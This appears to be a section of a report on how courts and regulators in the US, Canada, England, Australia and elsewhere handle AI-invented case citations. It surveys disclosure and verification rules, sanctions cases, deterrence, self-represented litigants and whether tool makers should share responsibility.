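
### Access to the law

Software must be able to open an opinion to check a citation against it. American court opinions are in the public domain, but no single free service has them all. PACER, the official system for federal court records, charges by the page, and commercial databases can cost up to $100 per search. About 10% of the citations in the briefs that Liu and colleagues collected had no match on CourtListener, mostly because they carried only a Westlaw or Lexis number. Even a complete free copy of an opinion may lack the page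 numbers and later history needed for a full check.

The arrangement is simpler in Canada, where the law societies maintain CanLII, a free database that covers courts in every part of the country. One Canadian decision on false citations is cited as 2025 HRTO 2715, at paragraph 37. This form identifies the tribunal, the decision and the paragraph without referring to a publisher's volume, so a reader can check it in any complete copy of the decision.

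Liu and colleagues see two ways to improve automated checking in the United States: widening public access or building checkers on top of the commercial databases. The second would probably be quicker, since those databases already have the page numbers and later history, but it would leave out self-represented litigants who have no subscription. The researchers warn that if using AI responsibly comes to require a subscription, hiring a lawyer may be cheaper and less risky.

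## What courts and regulators require, and what happens when checks fail

Anyone who files a document in court is responsible for its citations, even if they can't afford a commercial database to check them. The basic duties are older than language models, but courts have since added rules about AI. Some rules require filers to disclose that they used AI, and others require them to confirm that someone checked the cited authorities.

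### Duties older than AI

In US federal trial courts, the main duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who signs a filing, lawyer or not, certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. Signers certify only what they believe after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", so a false citation breaks the rule only if the court also finds that the signer checked too little. A signer who never looked up the cited case made no inquiry.

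An opponent who wants a penalty under Rule 11 must first give the signer 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. A judge who acts unprompted, as Castel did in *Mata*, does not have to wait.

States have similar rules. *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* (Paykin, 2026) lists six existing provisions that could apply to a lawyer who files invented cases in New York's courts. They include fines for frivolous conduct and a statute that allows triple damages against a lawyer who deceives a court. However, the statute requires intent to deceive, which a careless lawyer usually lacks.

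A disciplinary authority can suspend a lawyer from practice for breaking professional conduct rules, separately from any fine a judge imposes within a case. Under the ABA's model rules, lawyers must be competent and must supervise the people who work for them. The rule on candour forbids them to "knowingly" make a false statement of law to a court. A lawyer who files an invented case believing it is real has probably broken the competence rule but not the candour rule. Once the lawyer learns that the case is invented, the candour rule requires a correction, and hiding the error is a separate and more serious breach.

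The duty is wider for barristers in England and Wales, who must not mislead the court "knowingly or recklessly". A barrister who cites a case without caring whether it exists can therefore break the rule without knowing that the case is invented. English courts can criticise a lawyer publicly, make the lawyer pay costs, refer the matter to a regulator or start contempt proceedings, which can end in prison.

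Contempt depends heavily on what the lawyer knew. In *Ayinde*, Sharp found that the trainee barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings. The court chose not to start them, partly because the barrister was so junior and because questions remained about her supervision. The solicitor in *Al-Haroun* did not know that his client's cases were false, so his conduct did not meet the threshold. The court referred both lawyers to their regulators.

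### Rules on disclosing AI use

In the federal court for the Northern District of Texas, a lawyer who uses generative AI for a brief must disclose this on the first page under a separate heading. The judge can ask which parts the AI helped to prepare, according to Yeary (2026).

The Federal Court of Canada has a narrower rule, in a notice it issued in December 2023 and revised in May 2024. Paykin explains that the notice requires a declaration only if AI created or generated content in the document. Someone who used an AI tool to suggest changes to their own text does not have to declare it.

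A judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado requires more in the *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*. Every filing must state whether AI helped to draft it, and everyone who contributed to the drafting must sign that statement. If they used AI, each must certify that a person reviewed the AI's text for accuracy and that all the cited authorities exist.

Other courts have rejected compulsory disclosure. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) added an AI policy, Part 161, to the state's court rules on 1 June. Its position is that lawyers and parties should not have to disclose AI use, because their duties are the same for every document. But in July 2026 New York's legislature was considering a bill, A.8546, that would require a separate sworn statement with every paper drafted with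 generative AI.

Florida has gone further than New York by forbidding its lower courts to require disclosure. Several of those courts had issued their own orders on AI, which the Supreme Court of Florida (2026) called a "patchwork" of differing obligations. It replaced the orders with one statewide rule on checking authorities.

### Rules on verifying authorities

Florida's replacement is an amendment to rule 2.515, which the court adopted in May 2026 (No. SC2026-0673). Everyone who signs a filing now represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The rule applies to lawyers and people representing themselves, whether or not they used AI. It took effect on 15 June 2026, before the comment period closed on 11 August.

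People who sign court filings in Florida vouch for the grounds of their case only "to the best of" their knowledge, but their new promise about authorities has no such limit. A lawyer who checked carefully and still missed a false citation could therefore breach it. The court "may" impose sanctions but does not have to, so it can excuse an honest mistake.

Texas has proposed a similar but more specific promise. Under the Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026), signers would represent that they had verified the filing's accuracy, including that its "legal citations, quotations, and holdings are not fabricated". Under an official comment, the rule would not cover disputes about how to interpret real authorities. Otherwise, lawyers could accuse each other of fabrication whenever they read a case differently.

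The Texas court expected its amendments to take effect on 1 October 2026, but they were apparently not yet in force on 6 November. The list of orders published by the Supreme Court of Texas (2026) shows no final approval by that date, although the court finalised two other rules of civil procedure in October.

Other courts require verification only when the filer used AI. The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit adopted such a rule in November 2026. From the start of 2027, lawyers and self-represented litigants will have to certify that a person verified the authorities and quotations (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals imposes a similar duty in *Rule 1.17 Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, which covers any part of a document that AI produced or modified. Connecticut's state judges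 adopted a verification requirement in June 2026 that also covers evidence produced by AI (Law360, *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*).

New York lets each court decide whether lawyers must review AI-assisted papers for invented material. The Part 161 order includes that requirement only in a model rule, which courts may adopt. Where a court hasn't adopted it, lawyers have only the older duties. Paykin, by contrast, describes Part 161 as a statewide rule that imposes the requirement.

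California's proposal would change the rules of professional conduct for lawyers rather than the rules for court filings. According to the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence*, the state's supreme court asked the Bar in August 2025 to consider moving the Bar's advice on AI into the binding rules. The Bar drafted changes to six rules. One proposed comment to the rules, quoted by Pfefferkorn (2026), would have lawyers ensure that no authority they cite to a court is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context".

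Another comment, which also applies outside the courtroom, would require lawyers to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment" on any output they use for a client (LawNext, *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output*, 2026). Read literally, this would rule out the sampling of contracts that the ABA allows. The Bar was still seeking public comments on 22 June 2026 (Montgomery, *Public Comment Sought on Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct*, 2026), and in October Demir still described the candour change as a proposal.

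| Rule | When it applies | What the signer or lawyer must ensure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, rule 2.515 | every filing | authorities exist and are accurately cited | in force since June 2026 |
| Texas, Rule 13 | every filing | citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | not final by 6 November 2026 |
| Tenth Circuit | filings prepared with AI | a person verified authorities and quotations | starts in January 2027 |
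| New York, model rule | AI-assisted papers, in courts that adopt it | no fabricated cases, statutes or other material | optional since June 2026 |
| California, candour comment | every authority cited to a court | nothing fabricated, misstated or out of context | proposed |

The differences in wording between these rules matter because many false citations are to real cases. By Demir's count, someone cited a real authority for something it does not support in 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database. California's draft clearly covers this error, but New York's model rule, which addresses "fabricated or fictitious" material, might not. In Florida, a court would have to decide whether a lawyer who gives the right name and page but the wrong holding has "accurately cited" the case.

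### Restrictions on use

Few courts have tried to keep AI out of filings altogether. An order from the federal court for the Western District of North Carolina does require every brief to come with a certificate that it was prepared without AI, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. The order exempts AI built into standard research services such as Westlaw and Lexis, so a lawyer could comply and still repeat the mistake in *Farris*, which involved a Westlaw product.

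In a practice note that took effect in February 2025, the Supreme Court of New South Wales, Australia, barred using generative AI to write affidavits and witness statements, which should contain a person's own knowledge. It allowed AI for legal arguments, but the author had to verify that the authorities existed, were accurate and were relevant, and could not rely on AI alone to do so.

In June 2025, Texas Chief Justice Jimmy Blacklock said that banning AI from legal proceedings was "on the table", according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Chief Justice Open to Banning AI Across State Courts* (2025). A year later, his court instead proposed the verification rule, which lets lawyers use any tool.

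### Policies for courts themselves

Rules on filings don't cover errors that start in a judge's office. California addressed these errors in Rule 10.430, which took effect on 1 September 2025. Courts that allow generative AI had to adopt a policy on its use by 15 December 2025 (Hill, 2025, *Rule and Standard for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court-Related Work*). According to Demir, the policies must address hallucinated output.

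The Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) defines court staff to include contractors, volunteers and anyone else working for the court. This would include unpaid interns, which matters because an intern's use of ChatGPT led to the withdrawn CorMedix opinion in New Jersey.

California's rule covers judges only for tasks outside their adjudicative role. A separate provision, Standard 10.80, guides their use of AI in deciding cases but does not bind them. California may have chosen this to protect judicial independence, but as a result the binding rule does not cover the work in which an invented case does the most damage. New York adopted an interim policy for judges and court staff in October 2025, and Florida's courts can still set rules for their own employees.

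### How courts choose a penalty

Courts look at why the error happened, what harm it did, whether it had happened before and how the person behaved once caught. The number of invented cases matters less than one might expect. In 2024, the Second Circuit referred the lawyer Jae Lee to its grievance panel for citing one nonexistent case in a reply brief. In 2025, a federal court in Wyoming fined three lawyers from the injury firm Morgan & Morgan over eight invented cases.

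Courts can impose heavy fines on lawyers who did not mean to deceive them. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 decision of the California Court of Appeal, 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were invented. The lawyer explained that he had written a draft, used ChatGPT to improve it and checked the result for errors with other AI tools. He had not reread it before filing. The court fined him $10,000 and sent its opinion to the State Bar.

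His opponents asked for their legal fees, but the court awarded them none. They had not told the court about the invented quotations and seem to have learned of them only when the court raised the matter, so the court had no reason to pay them for finding the errors. The decision gives opposing lawyers a reason to check citations, though it puts some of the burden of one side's carelessness on the other.

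In a Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over invented authorities in a brief, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them in November 2026. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors, which may have helped the lawyer avoid a fine.

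Evasion has the opposite effect, as the Ohio lawyer Arleesha Wilson found. When a federal court asked her for copies of four cases from her brief, she sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). At a hearing, she offered three other cases with different courts or dates, or slightly different names. She did not admit that she had used AI and could not find the four cases until the judge questioned her. The court also found that she had misrepresented seven other cases, and ordered her to pay $7,500.

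The Supreme Court of Ohio suspended her indefinitely on 24 November 2026. The four invented cases were only part of the disciplinary complaint, which involved five client matters. Courts had ordered her to pay more than $647,000 in all. Of this, $625,000 was a malpractice judgment for a couple whose dispute over a roof she had neglected, and about 1% was the penalty for the invented cases.

The Sixth Circuit was harsher in *Whiting v. City of Athens* in March 2026. Two Tennessee lawyers had filed briefs with more than two dozen citations that were invented or misrepresented their sources, then refused to answer the court's questions about how they had prepared the briefs. The court fined them $15,000 each and ordered them to pay their opponents' legal fees.

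A client can lose the whole case if their lawyer keeps filing false citations. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a federal judge in New York entered a default judgment in February 2026 against a company whose lawyer had kept filing them after warnings. A default judgment means the other side wins without a trial.

| Matter | Penalty | Who bore it |
|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Hayes* | $1,500 | a federal public defender |
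| Delaware brief | $3,000 sanctions | two of three lawyers |
| *Mata* | $5,000 in total | two lawyers and their firm |
| Wilson, federal case | $7,500 | the lawyer |
| *Noland* | $10,000 | the lawyer |
| *Whiting* | $15,000 each, plus legal fees | two lawyers |
| *People v. Crabill* (Colorado) | suspension for a year and a day | the lawyer |
| *Flycatcher* | default judgment | the client |

The last penalty is the hardest to defend, because a client usually cannot tell whether a lawyer's citations are real. But a court that only fines the lawyer leaves the opponent to deal with repeated false filings. Texas's draft offers a reasonable compromise by requiring a judge to try lesser sanctions, or explain why they would not be enough, before striking a filing or dismissing a case. The Tenth Circuit's rule lists similar penalties, including treating the affected issue as waived, and some of these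 would also fall on clients.

### Whether existing duties are enough

Paykin argues that courts already have the powers they need, and cites the sanctions in *Mata* and similar cases as proof. Courts abroad have also relied on existing rules. In the Canadian case *Zhang v. Chen*, the court made a lawyer personally pay costs over cases that ChatGPT had invented. In *Ayinde*, Sharp relied on lawyers' existing duties and did not introduce a disclosure requirement.

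In June 2024, the Fifth Circuit dropped a proposed certification rule after criticism from lawyers, but reminded them that "'I used AI' will not be an excuse for an otherwise sanctionable offense". Individual judges have also withdrawn orders. According to Law360's tracker, one of them, Judge Fuentes, found his order no longer necessary and slightly burdensome.

The Tenth Circuit looked at the same problem two years later and reached the opposite conclusion. Its clerk, Chris Wolpert, agreed that lawyers already had to check their filings but said the court kept seeing AI-generated material that nobody had checked, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian report on a Reuters story. The unchecked material shows that the existing duties had not solved the problem, but a lawyer who ignores one duty to check may also ignore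 a second.

New rules can still help in smaller ways. A self-represented litigant is more likely to understand "the legal authorities exist" than "reasonable inquiry". An express rule also settles doubts about a court's power to punish, which is one reason Texas gives for its new appellate rule. Florida's version gave lawyers fewer rules to follow by replacing several local orders with a single sentence.

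The same disagreement has arisen over California's proposal. Indisputably's *California's Proposed Ethics Rules Emphasize Duty to Avoid AI Hallucinations* argues that the comments create no new duties and only explain how existing ones apply. That is largely right, since comments in California guide lawyers but cannot by themselves be grounds for discipline. But the candour rule forbids only knowing falsehoods, so a comment that reads a duty to verify into it could make courts quicker to treat a failure to check as dishonesty.

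### Whether disclosure helps

Supporters of disclosure can argue that it helps judges and opponents decide which filings to check first, and that signing a statement makes the filer stop and think. The first argument weakens as more filers use AI. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 2% of filings written with AI contain a false citation, compared with 0.2% of other filings. If 10% of filers use AI, the average risk is 0.38%, so a filing honestly disclosed as written with AI is about five times as risky as average. If 80% use AI, the average risk is 1.64%, and the same disclosure gives the judge little help in deciding which filings to check first.

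Defining AI is another difficulty. Paykin points out that New York's bill would cover spelling and grammar tools, software that makes scanned pages searchable, and citators. A careful lawyer would then have to disclose using tools that prevent errors. Canada's narrower wording avoids most of this but still leaves hard cases. In a comment on the Fifth Circuit's proposal, Carolyn Elefant asked whether a lawyer "uses" AI if she rewrites its draft and keeps only a few words.

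Lawyers also worry that disclosure would reveal work product, the notes and strategy that US law protects from opponents. One plaintiff raised this objection to a standing order on AI, apparently the Colorado one, and also argued that the order violated his right to free speech. The court rejected both arguments as "without merit" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). A brief statement that AI helped with a document reveals little about strategy, but complying with an order to identify each AI-written passage, which the Northern District of Texas allows, could reveal more.

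The people most likely to file false citations may also be the least likely to disclose AI use properly. The lawyers at K&L Gates in *Lacey* could not have disclosed AI use they did not know about. Colorado's order handles this better, because the lawyer who generated the outline would also have had to sign. For most courts, though, a promise from lawyers that the authorities exist seems more useful than a statement about which tools they used, because it addresses the error itself and a judge can check it by looking up the case.

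### Whether penalties deter

Liu and colleagues doubt that sanctions are working, because the number of filings with invented citations kept growing after *Mata* made headlines. They quote a federal court in Indiana that found lesser sanctions "insufficient to deter the conduct", and describe penalties as reactive and uneven. According to Henderson, however, Charlotin attributes part of the fall in new cases during 2026 to greater awareness. Publicity about sanctions probably contributed to that awareness. Neither trend shows whether sanctions work, because AI use, model quality and the attention of courts all changed at the same time.

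A rough calculation shows why fines alone may do little:

expected fine = chance of a false citation × chance of a penalty × size of the fine

At GPT-5.1's error rate, an estimated 53% of briefs with eleven citations would contain a false one, as calculated earlier. If courts penalised one in ten of the briefs with false citations, and the fine were $5,000, a lawyer who checked nothing would lose an average of $265 per brief. The 33 minutes of lookups estimated earlier would cost $165 at an assumed $300 an hour, so checking would be worthwhile.

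At the lower error rate of the best GPT-4o release, only 13% of briefs would contain a false citation. The expected fine would fall to $65, less than the cost of checking. Better models can therefore weaken the financial reason to check, even though each remaining error does as much harm as before. The calculation leaves out suspension, public embarrassment and the loss of clients, which probably worry most lawyers more than the fine.

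Fines also fail to deter people who don't know they are taking a risk or who never pay. Schwartz claimed in 2023 that he had not realised ChatGPT could invent cases. Few lawyers could credibly claim that now, but self-represented litigants still can. Wilson had agreed to pay her federal penalty at $250 a month but had made no payments by the time of her disciplinary hearing.

Raising the chance of detection may work better than raising the fine. Courts could run every filing through a citation lookup when it arrives and ask the filer about any case the software cannot find. Most flags may be wrong, so courts would have to ask before imposing a penalty.

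### People without lawyers

The newer rules mostly apply the same duty to lawyers and self-represented litigants. Rules in Florida, Connecticut and the Tenth Circuit cover both groups, as would a proposed rule in Texas. In the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas, the duty to verify AI output originally applied only to self-represented litigants. According to Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*, the court extended it to lawyers in an October 2025 order, after the number of faulty filings grew.

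The argument for holding people without lawyers to the same standard as lawyers is that an invented case wastes as much of the opponent's time whoever files it. Liu and colleagues quote a federal court in Virginia, which said that AI makes it easier for people without lawyers to file long documents and makes those documents more likely to contain false law.

The argument for leniency is that courts can't reasonably expect as much from people without lawyers, many of whom know little about hallucination and lack a lawyer's databases and training. One court observed that they also have the most to gain from AI, since it may be their only help. A large fine could end a valid claim if the person bringing it could not pay.

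Many judges warn litigants before penalizing them. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, two judges told a self-represented woman suing United Airlines that her filings contained hallucinated citations. They warned that if she did not check her citations, the court could strike her filings or restrict her right to make new ones. Starting with a warning seems fair, because a litigant who then files another false citation can't claim ignorance. Courts could also give the warning before anyone makes a mistake, such as on the forms that self-represented litigants fill in. Florida's order expressly lets the state's courts keep educating users about AI.

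### Whether tool makers should share responsibility

So far, courts have held the signer responsible, whatever tool produced the text. The lawyers in the Wyoming case had used their own firm's system, MX2.law, and the judge still sanctioned them individually. This is sensible as far as the duty to the court goes, because the signer chose the tool, knows how the citation will be used and can look it up in minutes.

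Companies that build models may also owe something to the people harmed by these errors, because they can reduce errors for millions of users at once and know far more than any user about how often their products guess. The claim against a company looks strongest when it has advertised reliability, as LexisNexis did for its linked citations. A lawyer who relied on such a promise would still owe the court a penalty but might have grounds to recover the money from the vendor.

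Warnings about errors give the makers of language models a strong defence. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely said that a real lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the company had repeatedly warned that ChatGPT could be wrong. Because this was a defamation case, the ruling does not decide what a company owes a user who cites an invented case in a court filing.

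In March 2026, an American subsidiary of the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI over the cost of answering a self-represented litigant's filings, arguing that ChatGPT had in effect practised law without a licence. If courts accepted that argument, companies might stop their models from answering legal questions at all. This would prevent some false filings but also take legal information away from people who cannot pay for a lawyer.
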